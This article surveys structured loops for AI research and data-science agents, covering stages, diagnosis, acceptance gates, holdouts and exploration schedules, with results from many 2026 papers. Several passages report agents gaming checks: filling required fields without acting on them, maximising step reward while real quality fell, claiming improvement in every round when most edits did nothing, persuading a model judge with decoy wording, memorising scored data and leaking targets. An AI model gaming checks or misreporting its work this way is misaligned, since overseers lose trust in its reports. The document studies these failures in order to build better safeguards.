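The read-only tools enforce the checks. Recomputing the figures guards against invented ones, but the harness can't tell whether the agent's explanation of them is right. Publishing the list of required fields also encourages the agent to fill them in without acting on them. For example, an agent that knew it had to report a count of missing values could print the count and leave the values as they were. *GRACE-DS* (Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues, 2026) keeps its criteria hidden for this reason.

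Some gates can also decide that nothing needs changing, which is riskier. *When Visual Critique Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested such a gate on 30 scientific plots that GPT-5.4-mini was revising. The gate raised scores from 76.34 to 79.08 on plots that revision had tended to make worse, but lowered them from 74.80 to 63.38 on plots that revision had tended to improve, because it suppressed some repairs and shrank others. The overall mean fell from 63.72 to 62.19. The sample is small, but a gate that judges by appearance will miss serious errors that look harmless. *CIPHER* (Heuillet and Peddiraju, 2026) uses a similar rule in a data science agent. One model reads the code and its logs after each run, and another edits the code only if the first finds a problem. The paper's main experiments vary the planning stage, so the effect of this rule is unknown.

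### How GRACE-DS works

GRACE-DS is a test environment for agents that build predictive models from tables. The agent works in eight states:

| State | What happens |
|---|---|
| Plan | The agent states its strategy, the metric and the risks |
| Data inspection | The agent runs read-only code on the columns, the target and possible faults in the data |
| Feature engineering | The agent defines reusable preprocessing |
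| Model | The agent fits a model and registers it as a candidate |
| Validate | The environment scores the candidate on validation data |
| Code | The agent runs any other calculation it needs |
| Code fix | The agent repairs a failure |
| Final submit | The environment scores the chosen candidate once, on hidden test data |

The agent sees the training data with labels and the validation data without them. A candidate has to accept raw rows and do all its own preprocessing, because the environment reruns it from scratch in a fresh process. This rules out models that work only with files left over from the agent's session.

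Before each run, the environment privately checks the data for problems such as missing values, duplicates, strong correlations, outliers and columns that look like identifiers, and builds a checklist of those it finds. Small programs called validators then check separately whether the agent noticed a problem and whether the candidate handles it. The agent gets only a general hint about what remains unresolved. In one run on a bank churn task, the first hint was that the metric was missing from the plan. The third candidate later scored an AUC of 0.8943. After feedback that this was below the best so far (0.9425), the agent switched to gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, and reached 0.9506.

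After each step the agent also receives a reward, which combines three parts:

`reward = 0.55 × performance + 0.15 × plan + 0.30 × code quality − penalties`

Penalties can remove at most 60 per cent of the total. Four serious errors set the reward for the step to zero: leaking the target, training on validation data, reaching private data and tampering with the protected copies of the data. The final result does not depend on this reward. The environment calculates it from the hidden test score:

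`quality = (score − baseline) / (oracle − baseline)`

The baseline is a trivial model and the "oracle" is an untuned reference model, so a score of 0 matches the trivial model and a score of 1 matches the reference. A run without a valid final score counts as zero in end-to-end quality.

Tsymbalov and colleagues tested eight models, from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to smaller open-weight ones, on ten tasks. Each model did each task six times (three ways of splitting the data, twice each), which gives 480 runs per method. Each run allowed at most eight model calls. The main methods were:

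- **Single shot:** one attempt at a model.
- **Unstructured agent:** the agent keeps its workspace and sees errors and validation scores, but has no stages or hints.
- **Restarts:** four independent attempts, from which the environment picks the best on validation data. The call-matched version makes eight.
- **Fixed stages:** the environment dictates the order: plan, inspect, engineer features, model, then refine.
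- **Flexible stages:** the agent chooses the order, with instructions to plan, build a simple model and then inspect the data.

| Method | End-to-end quality | Quality of scored runs | Valid runs | Calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single shot | 0.536 | 0.604 | 88.8% | 1.0 | 2,400 |
| Unstructured agent | 0.527 | 0.762 | 69.2% | 6.1 | 19,900 |
| Restarts | 0.672 | 0.697 | 96.5% | 4.0 | 10,200 |
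| Call-matched restarts | 0.686 | 0.716 | 95.8% | 8.0 | 20,400 |
| Fixed stages | 0.655 | 0.779 | 84.2% | 8.0 | 47,400 |
| Flexible stages | 0.754 | 0.779 | 96.9% | 7.6 | 43,200 |

The researchers also compared flexible stages with four of the other methods in matched pairs, with the same model, task and data split on both sides:

| Flexible stages compared with | Gain in end-to-end quality | 95% confidence interval |
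|---|---|---|
| Single shot | 0.218 | 0.182 to 0.255 |
| Unstructured agent | 0.227 | 0.187 to 0.267 |
| Restarts | 0.082 | 0.050 to 0.113 |
| Call-matched restarts | 0.068 | 0.038 to 0.098 |

### Where the gains came from

Most of the gain over the unstructured agent comes from more valid submissions. When that agent got a final score, its models were almost as good as those built with flexible stages (0.762 against 0.779). On validation data, its best candidates scored slightly higher (0.760 against 0.737). But it broke the environment's rules in 138 of its 480 runs. If it had finished as reliably as the agent with flexible stages, with models of the same quality as before, its end-to-end quality would have been about 0.74. A team whose harness already guarantees valid output should therefore expect much less than the reported gain of 0.227.

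Restarts nearly always ended in a valid submission, so the gain over them comes from better models. Almost all of that gain comes from one task, lattice-physics, in which the agent predicts the results of nuclear fuel simulations. Flexible stages scored 0.983 on it, call-matched restarts 0.356 and a single shot 0.080. Over the other nine tasks, the average gain over call-matched restarts is only about 0.006, and restarts did better on six of them, including the bank churn task (0.701 against 0.655). The confidence interval in the table describes runs on these ten tasks and does not show how often a new task would resemble lattice-physics.

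The budgets were equal in calls but not in tokens. Flexible stages used about twice as many tokens as eight restarts, so an equal token budget would have allowed about 17 restarts. But the eight restarts took two and a half times as long (251 seconds on average, compared with 101 for flexible stages).

The evidence for structure is clearer on leakage. Serious errors, all of them forms of leakage, occurred in 34 of the 480 runs with call-matched restarts, compared with one run with flexible stages and none with fixed stages. Restarts have more chances to make such an error. A single shot made one in 4 of 480 runs, and eight independent attempts at that rate would give about 31 runs with an error. But the staged agents made about as many calls as the call-matched restarts and almost no serious errors. It is unclear whether inspection or the hints prevented them.

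Fixed stages scored 0.655, slightly below the 0.672 and 0.686 of plain restarts, though a method that uses more than twice as many tokens should do better. When a run got a score, fixed stages produced models as good as those from flexible stages. The problem was again unfinished runs, most of them from two LLMs. With fixed stages, Qwen3-Next-80B produced a valid submission in only 38.3 per cent of its runs and GPT-OSS-120B in 70.0 per cent, while the other six LLMs averaged 94.2 per cent. With flexible stages, those two rose to 86.7 and 95.0 per cent. Tsymbalov and colleagues conclude that rigid workflows are safe mainly for the strongest models. *A-Train* raises nearly the opposite concern, that structure holds strong agents back, although a strong model can follow a rule easily and still not benefit from it.

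### What removing a stage costs

The most direct evidence on inspection comes from runs in which the researchers removed one stage and left the rest alone. The table gives the change in end-to-end quality:

| Stage removed | From fixed stages | From flexible stages |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | −0.073 | not tested |
| Data inspection | −0.065 | −0.084 |
| Feature engineering | +0.004 | −0.022 |

Both losses from removing inspection are statistically significant. The result for fixed stages is more informative because agents made almost the same number of calls with and without inspection (7.98 and 7.96). Without inspection, they used the freed call for something else and still did worse, so inspection was more useful here than whatever replaced it. With flexible stages, agents without inspection made about 0.9 fewer calls per run, which may explain part of the loss.

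Inspection seems to have improved the models as well as the chance of finishing with a valid score. Without it, the quality of scored runs fell from 0.779 to 0.747 with fixed stages and to 0.739 with flexible ones. This drop accounts for a little under half of the total loss in each case, and the rest comes from more runs ending without a valid score.

Removing planning from the fixed sequence left the quality of scored runs nearly unchanged (0.783 against 0.779) but cut the share of valid runs by 9.8 percentage points, so the plan mainly helped agents to finish. Removing feature engineering made no clear difference, because agents often did the preprocessing in the model stage instead.

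These runs test an inspection stage, which is a weaker requirement than a gate before every round. The fixed sequence has one inspection near the start. Under the prompt for flexible stages, the agent should build a simple model before it looks closely at the data, and follow this order "when feasible". A strict gate before every change would use about half of an eight-call budget, and GRACE-DS does not show whether a second or third inspection would improve results enough to justify the calls it uses.

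Structure is also a bigger disadvantage when the budget is small. Tsymbalov and colleagues checked what each method had achieved after two, four and six calls in the finished runs. After two calls, flexible stages had produced a working candidate in 35 per cent of runs, compared with 97 per cent for restarts. To estimate quality, they credited a run only if it had already built the candidate it would eventually submit. By that measure, flexible stages trailed after two calls (0.096 against 0.252), were roughly level after four (0.447 against 0.412) and led after six (0.641 against 0.560). The agents had an eight-call limit, so an agent told it had only two might have skipped the preliminary steps.

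The tasks also limit the result, since all ten use tabular data and most of the datasets are small or cut to a tenth of their rows. Agents are instructed to use a few simple models with settings chosen by hand, and the environment penalises automated searches over settings. This keeps the focus on planning and correction, but it leaves out the search that takes up most of a long machine learning run, where a good diagnosis might save more time or matter less. With flexible stages, the agent must also name a second, different kind of model in its plan, and it may not stop early unless it has validated several candidates of at least two kinds. The comparison with fixed stages therefore changes more than the order of the steps.

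Passing checks is a poor goal in itself. In two further sets of runs, agents were prompted to maximise the step-by-step reward, which rose by 0.003 and 0.014 while end-to-end quality fell by 0.050 and 0.039.

### Sorting a failure into a bug or missing knowledge

After a failed round, the next step depends on the kind of failure. An agent that has mixed up two variables should reread its code. Rereading won't help an agent that doesn't know which units a library expects, and in a plain retry loop it may guess for several rounds.

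Yan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OPENSKILL*, built this distinction into a loop. Their agent gets a task description but no tests and no example answers. It researches the subject on the web and writes a "skill", a set of instructions and scripts for doing the task. A separate model session writes tests based on facts it can check independently, such as the number of rows in a public data set. When a test fails, the loop continues as follows:

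1. The harness collects the failed tests, usually with a suggested cause.
2. A small, cheap model reads this report and the knowledge gathered so far. It answers with one of two labels, which mean "the agent can fix this alone" and "knowledge is missing".
3. For a bug, the agent receives only the test feedback.
4. For missing knowledge, the harness runs a targeted web search and adds the result to the feedback. It allows three such searches per task.
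5. The agent revises the skill, and the harness runs the tests again. The loop ends when all tests pass or after three revisions.

The harness decides whether to search, so the agent can't skip the search. If the sorting call itself fails, the harness treats the failure as a bug.

On SkillsBench, a benchmark of tasks in eleven fields, the full system raised the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 from 25.5 to 43.6 per cent. Yan and colleagues did not remove the sorting step on its own, so its share of the gain is unknown. They removed larger parts of the system on SocialMaze, a test of social reasoning. Skills written with neither web research nor tests scored 74.5 per cent, compared with 80.6 with research alone, 80.8 with tests alone and 82.7 with both. The same model scored 81.6 per cent without a skill, so most of the gain from research and tests on this benchmark only offset the harm done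 by a badly informed skill.

A correct diagnosis also depends on an accurate failure report. On 84 SkillsBench tasks, the agent's own tests agreed with the real outcome 60.7 per cent of the time. They reported failure on 26 tasks, but the solution was correct on 8 of these, and in 5 of the 8 the tests themselves had broken down. The sorting step has no label for a faulty test, so it would have to label the problem a bug or a gap in knowledge. Either way, the agent would then change something that works. The test session can try to repair its own broken tests between rounds.

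The SocialMaze score was highest with a limit of three feedback rounds and fell to 79.9 per cent with five and 78.0 per cent with ten. Yan and colleagues attribute the decline to skills that fit the homemade tests too closely.

### Choosing which part to change

Google's MLE-STAR uses a diagnosis to decide where in a program to work. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *MLE-STAR*, observed that earlier agents often rewrote the whole program in every round and moved on from one part before exploring it properly. Their system therefore begins each round with an ablation, an experiment that switches off or alters parts of a program one at a time to see how the score changes:

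1. The agent writes a script that disables or modifies two or three parts of the current program, preferably parts that earlier ablations did not cover.
2. The harness runs the script, and a model summarises the results.
3. Another model call picks the block of code with the largest effect on the score, favouring blocks the system has not yet worked on, and drafts a plan for improving it.
4. The system tries four plans on that block alone. Each later plan takes the scores of the earlier ones into account.
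5. It keeps the best version if that beats the current program, and starts again with a new ablation. The experiments used four such rounds.

In one competition, the task was to predict which passengers of a fictional spaceship had vanished into another dimension. The program's validation accuracy was 0.8196. It fell to 0.8102 without the step that puts numerical columns on the same scale and to 0.7886 without the step that converts categories into numbers, and it stayed at 0.8196 without the step that fills in missing values. According to the summary, converting categories mattered most and filling in missing values had no significant effect. But the accuracy without that step equals the original to all sixteen printed decimal places, which suggests that the script may never have switched the step off. A gate that checks only whether an ablation has run would still accept this result.

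Even a correct ablation measures only how much the program depends on a part. To choose what to work on, the agent needs an estimate of how much a better version of that part would add. The category step may be essential but already as good as it can be. Another part may show a small effect because it is badly done, which could make it the best one to improve.

On 22 past competitions from the data science site Kaggle, MLE-STAR won a medal in 43.9 per cent of attempts using Gemini 2.0 Flash. With the same model, AIDE, an earlier agent that searches through a tree of candidate programs, won one in 25.8 per cent. Without its step for combining several finished programs, MLE-STAR won one in 37.9 per cent. The standard errors are five to six percentage points. The two agents also differ in other ways, notably that MLE-STAR searches the web for suitable models before it starts. Nam and colleagues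 found the largest improvements in the early rounds and conjecture that this is because the ablation directs the agent to the most influential parts first. However, early rounds tend to bring the largest gains in any loop, because the easy improvements are still available. A better test would run the same system with the block chosen at random.

MLE-STAR has two further checks on the data, and the paper shows what happens without each of them in one competition. The first check makes sure that the initial program uses all the files provided. In a materials science competition, Gemini 2.0 Flash had loaded the main table and ignored the files describing the crystals' geometry. With the check, the prediction error fell from 0.0591 to 0.0559. The second check looks for leaks in the data preparation before the harness scores a program. Without it, the agent in the spaceship competition built features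 from the values it was supposed to predict. Over the run, test accuracy fell from 0.8033 to 0.7343, but validation accuracy rose from 0.8188 to 0.8677, so a loop that used only the validation score would have counted this as progress.

### Raw logs instead of scores

How much an agent has to read for a useful diagnosis is a separate question. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, tested this with a loop in which Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, wrote and revised harnesses for another model. The second model's job was to classify texts, for example to name the criminal charge that fits a description of a case. The researchers varied what Claude Code could read about earlier attempts:

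| Available to the agent | Median accuracy of its harnesses | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Code, scores and raw logs | 50.0% | 56.7% |

The summaries, which a language model wrote, added almost nothing to the scores. The median harness found with raw logs beat the best one from either other condition. Lee and colleagues suggest that summaries leave out the details that would connect a failure to its cause. These accuracies were measured on the examples used during the search. On separate test data, the harness they selected reached 48.6 per cent, compared with 40.9 per cent for the best hand-designed one.

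Each condition had the same number of trial harnesses, but the amount of reading could differ. A single evaluation can produce up to ten million tokens of logs, far more than a model can take in at once, so the agent searches the files and opens what it needs. In a run on coding tasks, it read a median of 82 files per round. About 41 per cent were code from earlier attempts, 40 per cent were logs and 6 per cent were scores or summaries.

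No gate required this reading. The instructions explained where the files were and how to inspect them, and the agent decided what to open. The experiment shows the value of keeping raw logs available, and it suggests that a strong agent may use them without being required to. Lee and colleagues think the approach became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents improved a great deal, so weaker agents might need the gate.

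The coding run gives an example of such a diagnosis. The starting harness solved 64.4 per cent of the tasks. The agent's first two revisions each combined a plausible bug fix with a rewritten prompt, and scored 58.9 and 57.8 per cent. In the third round the agent noticed that the two failed revisions contained different fixes but the same new prompt. It tested the fixes with the old prompt, and the score rose to 63.3 per cent. A plain loop that restores the saved version after each failure would have discarded the evidence for this comparison.

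Three more revisions failed. In the seventh round, the agent kept the harness's existing logic and added a step before the first model call. A single shell command lists the working directory, the installed programming languages, the package managers and the available memory, and the harness adds the result to the prompt. This was the best version of the run. On TerminalBench-2, a benchmark of command-line work, the final harness solved 76.4 per cent of the tasks with Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7 per cent for the hand-built harness it was based on. With the smaller Haiku 4.5, it solved 37.6 per cent, compared with 33.7 per cent. The search and the final scoring used the same 89 tasks, so some of this lead may be luck.

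The added step is itself a required inspection, but ordinary software runs it, so it needs no extra model calls. After every round, a churn harness could likewise count missing values and duplicates, compute the AUC for each group, and show the agent the results. The agent would then use its calls to explain the figures, which ordinary software can't do.

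## Checks on a result before it is kept

Even after a good diagnosis, a loop needs a check on whether the agent's change worked. In a plain retry loop, the agent often judges this itself, or the loop keeps any change that raises a single score. Agents are poor judges of their own changes, and each extra round is another chance for a worthless change to pass by luck. The acceptance gate in a structured loop is meant to guard against both problems.

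### When the agent judges its own work

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent edit a website's sign-up pages to get more sign-ups. A program simulated the visitors, whose behaviour depended on things like the size of the page and the number of steps, and the agent had no access to this program. The researchers changed only who decided whether to keep an edit. They ran each version three times, with six rounds per run, from a starting point of about 33 sign-ups:

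| Who decides | Useless or harmful edits kept | Real improvements kept | Sign-ups at the best point | Sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 100% | 100% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that reads the files | 40% | 63% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The measured number of sign-ups | 0% | 100% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but 56 per cent of its edits had no effect or did harm. In one run where it judged itself, sign-ups rose from 33 to 104 in three rounds. It then added testimonials and other standard marketing devices, and sign-ups fell to 91.

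The stronger model knew the usual advice about web pages but not how these visitors would respond. The same model made no errors on a second task, where it could check written requirements in the files, so a model judge can work well when the evidence is in what it reads. The zero in the last row follows from the rule itself, and three runs per version are too few to measure the differences precisely. The measured gate wrongly rewarded the agent for removing email verification, because the simulator counted sign-ups rather than genuine users.

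An agent can also persuade a model judge with wording alone. In *Local-First RSI*, Wang and Kong (2026) tested a judge on edits to a summarisation prompt. Across three trials, they planted eleven decoy edits that were written to please a judge but improved the summaries little or not at all. The judge kept eight decoys and never kept the one genuine improvement in each trial. A fixed program that checked the summaries for required items kept every genuine improvement and no decoys.

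### How repeated testing lets worthless changes through

A measured score avoids these problems but is still subject to luck. Suppose a gate has a 5 per cent false-positive rate, so that a worthless change passes one time in twenty. By the same formula as for restarts, the chance that at least one of N worthless changes passes, if the tests are independent, is:

`1 − 0.95^N`

| Worthless changes tested | Chance that at least one passes |
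|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99% |

Over the 50 rounds of the churn loop, two or three worthless changes would pass on average. The plain version would let more through because it keeps any change that scores higher, and a change with no real effect has a roughly even chance of beating the starting model on a given sample of customers.

In practice the tests are not independent, because rounds reuse the same data and many proposals resemble one another. In *Can a search hold its own bar?*, Gençay (2026) found that about a hundred trading strategies proposed by an agent behaved like six to eight independent ones. For seven independent tests the formula gives 30 per cent, which is lower than 99 per cent but still six times the nominal rate.

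*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured how far a loop's own score exceeds its accuracy on unseen examples. Models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions, and the loop kept any rewrite that scored better on a fixed set of examples. With 16 examples in the set, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points above accuracy on 600 unseen examples. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points above. When a newer model started from good instructions, the scores of loops with 16 examples rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while real accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first and did not change on the second.

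One remedy is to raise the bar as the number of trials grows. Gençay's loop scores each strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns. It accepts a strategy only if the score exceeds what the luckiest of N worthless strategies would be expected to reach:

`bar = standard deviation of all scores so far × K(N)`

K(N) is about 1.6 for ten strategies and 2.5 for a hundred. With this threshold, 36 of 37 searches reported no discovery, while all 16 searches without it reported a strategy. None of the strategies selected with or without the threshold had a Sharpe ratio clearly different from zero on later data, so the 36 reports of no discovery look justified.

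An agent could game this bar, though, by adding a batch of mediocre near-copies. These shrink the standard deviation faster than they raise K(N), which lowers the bar for the current favourite. Gençay guards against this by setting a minimum standard deviation and never letting the bar fall.

### A higher average that hides a worse result

A score can mislead even when luck plays no part, because an average over many groups can rise while one group gets much worse. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026) gives an example from an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns in each part of the world. An agent running GPT-5.5 looked for a better formula, using inputs such as dryness, rainfall and temperature. The formula had to be the same everywhere, without coordinates or special rules for named regions.

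The existing model predicts too much fire in places that rarely burn. The obvious repair is a term that lowers the prediction, but this term can also lower it in boreal forests, which do burn. In one run the agent produced two versions of such a repair:

| Candidate | Global score | Change in boreal score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 | Demoted |
| Gentler | 0.6767 | −0.004 | Accepted |

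The global scores differ by 0.0007, which is within the noise of the evaluation, and a loop that keeps the highest score would choose the candidate that damages the boreal forests. Srinivasan and Paragiri put the decision in a second loop outside the agent:

1. A monitoring program starts the agent and waits until an evaluation has finished and its result files have stopped changing.
2. It sends a summary of the evidence, including the regional effects, to a separate model session that acts as judge.
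3. The judge assigns the candidate a role and recommends whether to intervene.
4. The monitor does nothing, sends the agent a correction, or tells it to continue.
5. The run ends only when the monitor records it as finished, even if the agent has already written its final report.

A result can have one of five roles. A *score winner* has the best global score but fails the regional test, while a *defended candidate* does well on both. A *tradeoff* repairs one part of the world and damages another. An *informative failure* rules out a direction, and a *rejected shortcut* is not a legitimate solution.

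The judge classified the aggressive candidate as unacceptable after the agent had finished evaluating it. In another run, the monitor reopened a search that the agent had treated as complete and made the agent try more combinations. The extra search found nothing better, and the agent kept the baseline.

The researchers had first tried adding a paragraph to the prompt that told the agent to borrow mechanisms from other fields. The agent combined mechanisms earlier, but it still stopped after one shallow pass, and its final results were no better. Because that paragraph was about finding ideas, its failure is weak evidence on whether an instruction could improve the decision to accept a result. The original prompt is more relevant, because it already required regional checks, and an agent working under it without the outside loop still made results worse in the boreal regions.

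Instructions do prevent some faults. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, one agent memorised the recordings the loop scored it on, but stopped once the prompt included a paragraph about an upcoming test on held-out data.

The clearest evidence for the outside loop comes from a single run, and Srinivasan and Paragiri did not measure how often the loop changes an outcome. The judge was the same model as the agent, so any advantage it had came from its separate position and the evidence it received. A few lines of code could check for a known risk instead. For example, the churn loop could reject any model whose AUC for new customers falls by more than 0.01.

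Such a rule needs a fixed point of comparison. If it compares each candidate only with the current model, it can accept ten changes that each worsen the result for new customers by 0.01, for a total of 0.10. *TAME* (2026) compares every task category with its starting level or its best level so far. In its prompt-editing experiments, a category got worse in 13 of 30 runs without such a reference point and in none of 30 with one.

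### Gates and a single-use holdout in finance

Trading research has both problems at once, since an agent can test strategies cheaply and past prices contain many patterns that will not recur. Zhang (2026), in *Hard to Fool*, describes a loop that lets a model propose strategies but leaves every decision to fixed code. It divides the price history into three consecutive periods:

1. The model describes a strategy in a fixed vocabulary. It writes no code, so it can't tamper with the evaluation.
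2. The loop refuses duplicates and near-duplicates before testing them, and allows at most two candidates from each family of ideas. A budget of 50 trials therefore pays for 50 distinct ideas.
3. It tests each remaining candidate on the first period, called discovery.
4. When the discovery budget is spent, at most three of the candidates that passed every gate go on to the second period, validation. The statistical test there is stricter if more candidates are on the shortlist.
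5. A survivor may be tested once on the last period, the holdout. The loop first writes a permanent receipt, so even a crash uses up the attempt.

A candidate must pass every gate. It must make money after trading costs, even if those costs are higher than expected. The lower end of a statistical estimate of its profit must be above zero, and the candidate must have made enough trades. A ranking score is used to choose only among candidates that pass every gate, so a large profit can't make up for too few trades.

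The loop also records every proposal, refusal, crash and result in an append-only log. Each entry contains a hash of the one before it, and the campaign stops if anyone edits, removes or reorders an entry. This keeps the count of trials accurate, which is necessary for judging how likely it is that a winning result was due to luck.

The most instructive case is a strategy for selling one-day options on QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 share index. It traded on Mondays and Tuesdays when the payment on offer was high enough:

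| | Discovery | Validation | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio | 2.94 | 3.34 | 0.26 |
| Profit per trade (% of the spread's width) | 5.69 | 4.82 | 0.52 |
| Trades | 221 | 43 | 72 |

The strategy passed every gate in the first two periods. On the holdout it passed eight of nine and made a small profit, but the loop rejected it because it lost money in one half of the period. A loop that accepted any validation Sharpe ratio above 3 would have kept it. The weaker holdout result may reflect earlier luck, a change in the market or both, and one holdout isn't enough to tell which. Gençay found a similar fall in an earlier study, *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), where the Sharpe ratio of the best of about a hundred strategies dropped from 1.69 to 0.18 on later years.

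Most of Zhang's roughly two dozen campaigns ended in rejection, and two findings met the standards set for them in advance. But gates catch only the faults that somebody has anticipated, as with the hidden validators in GRACE-DS. One options strategy passed every validation gate although 56 per cent of its payoff came from the general rise in the market, so Zhang added a check for market movements. In another campaign, "buy after a 20-day fall" and "buy after a 20-day rise" both passed discovery because prices had mostly gone up, and Zhang then added a rule to test each condition against its opposite.

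### The Philadelphia Fed's protocol

Shin designed a simpler protocol for economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, with the strict check only at the end. The search follows Karpathy's keep-or-restore loop and logs every attempt. The researcher then scores the final script once on a holdout that was never in the agent's workspace.

In the forecasting study, the run that cut the error by 49 per cent on the search data still beat the simple average by 19 per cent on the holdout. The best methods from the original study beat it by less than 3 per cent. However, the holdout is too short to rule out chance.

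The third run shows that a loop can make a method worse while improving its search score. An earlier version of the method had 13 per cent less error than the simple average on the search data and about the same error as the average on the holdout. Later additions improved the search score further but made the method worse than the average on the holdout. This became clear only after the search was over, when the method was tested on the holdout. The holdout can't be used again to choose between new versions, because it would then become part of the search data. And if the language model learned about the same years in training, the holdout isn't entirely unseen.

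The instructions told the agents to tune one method and not to combine it with others, but the log shows that their searches drifted towards combinations. The scoring program could not enforce that instruction because it measured only the forecast error.

### What strict gates reject

If a real improvement has a 90 per cent chance of passing each of eight independent gates, it will pass all eight only 43 per cent of the time. One of Zhang's options strategies met seven of eight conditions and narrowly missed the other. Zhang kept to the rule and rejected it. This strictness protects against wishful thinking, but it may have discarded a useful strategy.

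Strict gates can reject many more real improvements when the test set is small. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) calculates how often a gate accepts an edit that raises an agent's true success rate by 7.5 percentage points. A gate that keeps any higher score accepts the edit in 96 per cent of decisions, while one that requires significance at the 5 per cent level accepts it in 8 per cent. Correcting for the whole run can make a gate miss even more improvements. *PACE* (2026) limits the risk of a false acceptance in each decision, and a variant that also adjusted across rounds sometimes missed the real improvement entirely.

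Zheng (2026), in *On the Boundary of Admission Gates*, measured both kinds of error by hiding five real signals among 40 artificial strategies. The table compares always taking the best-looking strategy with taking one only if it passes four gates. The *t* value measures how far a real signal stands out from the noise:

| Strength of the real signals (*t*) | Wrong choices without gates | Runs in which the gates accept anything | Wrong choices among those accepted |
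|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 59% | 1.7% | 40% |
| 1.44 | 24% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 2.87 | 1% | 60.3% | 0% |
| 5.74 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The gates help most when signals are fairly weak, but then they accept almost nothing, so the 40 per cent in the first row is based on only about seven accepted strategies. When signals are strong, there are no errors for them to prevent. Zheng also found that a badly defined gate can reject everything. When the gates used total returns instead of returns relative to the market, they rejected even the strongest real signals, and the output looked just like that of a search that had found nothing.

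Better measurement can reduce both kinds of error. Wang and Kong's loop accepted nothing for 30 rounds, although the average change was positive. Its scoring was too coarse, and its test did not separate the effect of an edit from differences in difficulty between tasks. They switched to finer scores and compared results on the same tasks before and after the edit, and the loop accepted an improvement in the next round.

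A stricter gate does not necessarily improve the final result. Over whole runs in Hu and Tang's experiments, none of the stricter rules beat simply keeping whichever result scored higher. On question classification, a 5 per cent significance test lowered final accuracy by 7.4 and 12.3 points for two models. Evaluating on 256 examples instead of 16 raised it by 10.5 and 6.4 points, but required sixteen times as much evaluation. Results were more favourable in *GRASP* (2026), where adding a held-out gate to five existing methods for improving medical agents raised their scores by 1.6 to 15.0 points on familiar kinds of task, though not on unfamiliar ones.

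How strict a gate should be therefore depends on what happens to an accepted change. If it goes live at once, as on the sign-up pages, each false acceptance does immediate harm. In an offline search, the loop can accept changes more freely and leave the strict test to the end. Hu and Tang scored the first and last versions on 64 unused examples, using a tenth of the evaluation budget. They found that this removed the average bias in the reported gain, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

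A gate can also reject a candidate without deleting it. Zheng separates "pending", for candidates with too little evidence, from "rejected", for those with evidence against them, and Srinivasan and Paragiri's loop records tradeoffs and informative failures. The churn loop could set aside a model that helps new customers but slightly lowers the overall AUC, and let the agent work on it further while the saved model stays in place. Neither study measured how much useful progress this would preserve.

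## Exploration on a fixed schedule

An acceptance gate protects the best version so far but doesn't make the agent look for a different one. A schedule fixed before the run does, by reserving part of the budget for new approaches. *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) tested such a schedule at Microsoft Research. At preset points, the loop starts four new agents from the current files, each with an empty chat context, and continues with the highest-scoring one.

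### Idea basins

Cai and colleagues first ran the same agent eight times on p171, a problem adapted from a programming contest, with the same model, the same instructions and an empty workspace each time. The scores leveled off at different points, ending between 68.3 and 100.0, and much more spending did not close the gaps. So the run that ended at 68.3 missed a better solution that the same agent could find. Most earlier experiments on early settling needed artificial tasks to show this.

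*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports similar flattening on AHC014, another contest problem that Cai and colleagues used. Its agents slowed down within runs of up to 72 hours and stopped finding improvements well before they had exhausted the possible ones. Strong human contestants kept improving for days, and the top ten overtook the agents.

Scores can't show whether the weaker runs were stuck on one approach, so Cai and colleagues also built a map of the submitted programs:

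1. They removed exact duplicates and took up to 51 evenly spaced submissions from each run.
2. A language model rewrote each program as a specification under fixed headings. The specification kept the algorithm and every numerical setting but left out variable names, comments and layout.
3. The same model compared the specifications three at a time and ranked the three pairs by how similar their approaches were. It saw neither the scores nor the order of submission. Most maps use 6,375 of these judgments.
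4. An algorithm called t-STE placed the programs on a plane so that those judged more alike lie closer together.

In the churn task, for example, the model might compare two boosted-tree programs with different learning rates and one neural network program. It should rank the two boosted-tree programs as most similar, even if one of them shares most of its text with the neural network program. Without the rewriting step, two files with a common ancestor could seem similar just because their text is similar.

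On the p171 map, each run's submissions mostly stay in one area. A clustering algorithm divides the map into five such areas, which Cai and colleagues call idea basins. The harness summarised the agents' chat histories from time to time, but this was not enough to move the agents to other basins.

To validate the maps, the researchers fitted each one to 80 per cent of the judgments and tested it on the rest. Across five tasks, the maps reproduced an average of 85 per cent of the unused judgments, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 56 per cent for a rule that always treats programs from the same run as more similar. A second mapping algorithm, which is less likely to exaggerate the gaps between clusters, reproduced 83 per cent and gave similar clusters with blurrier edges.

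These checks compare the maps only with the judgments of one language model, and a human expert might separate the approaches differently. Some clustering is also inevitable, because each submission is usually an edited version of the one before. The link between basins and scores is more informative. On AHC014, the two best runs share one basin and all the other runs are in another. On a job-shop task, in which the agent schedules jobs on machines, the basins overlap and runs move freely between them. Cai and colleagues draw no conclusions about basins from that task.

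### The algorithm

Cai and colleagues write the state of a run as a pair (W, C), where W is the workspace and C is the chat context. Their method combines two operations:

```
fork:    (W, C)  ->  several copies, which then work separately
flush:   (W, C)  ->  (W, empty)
```

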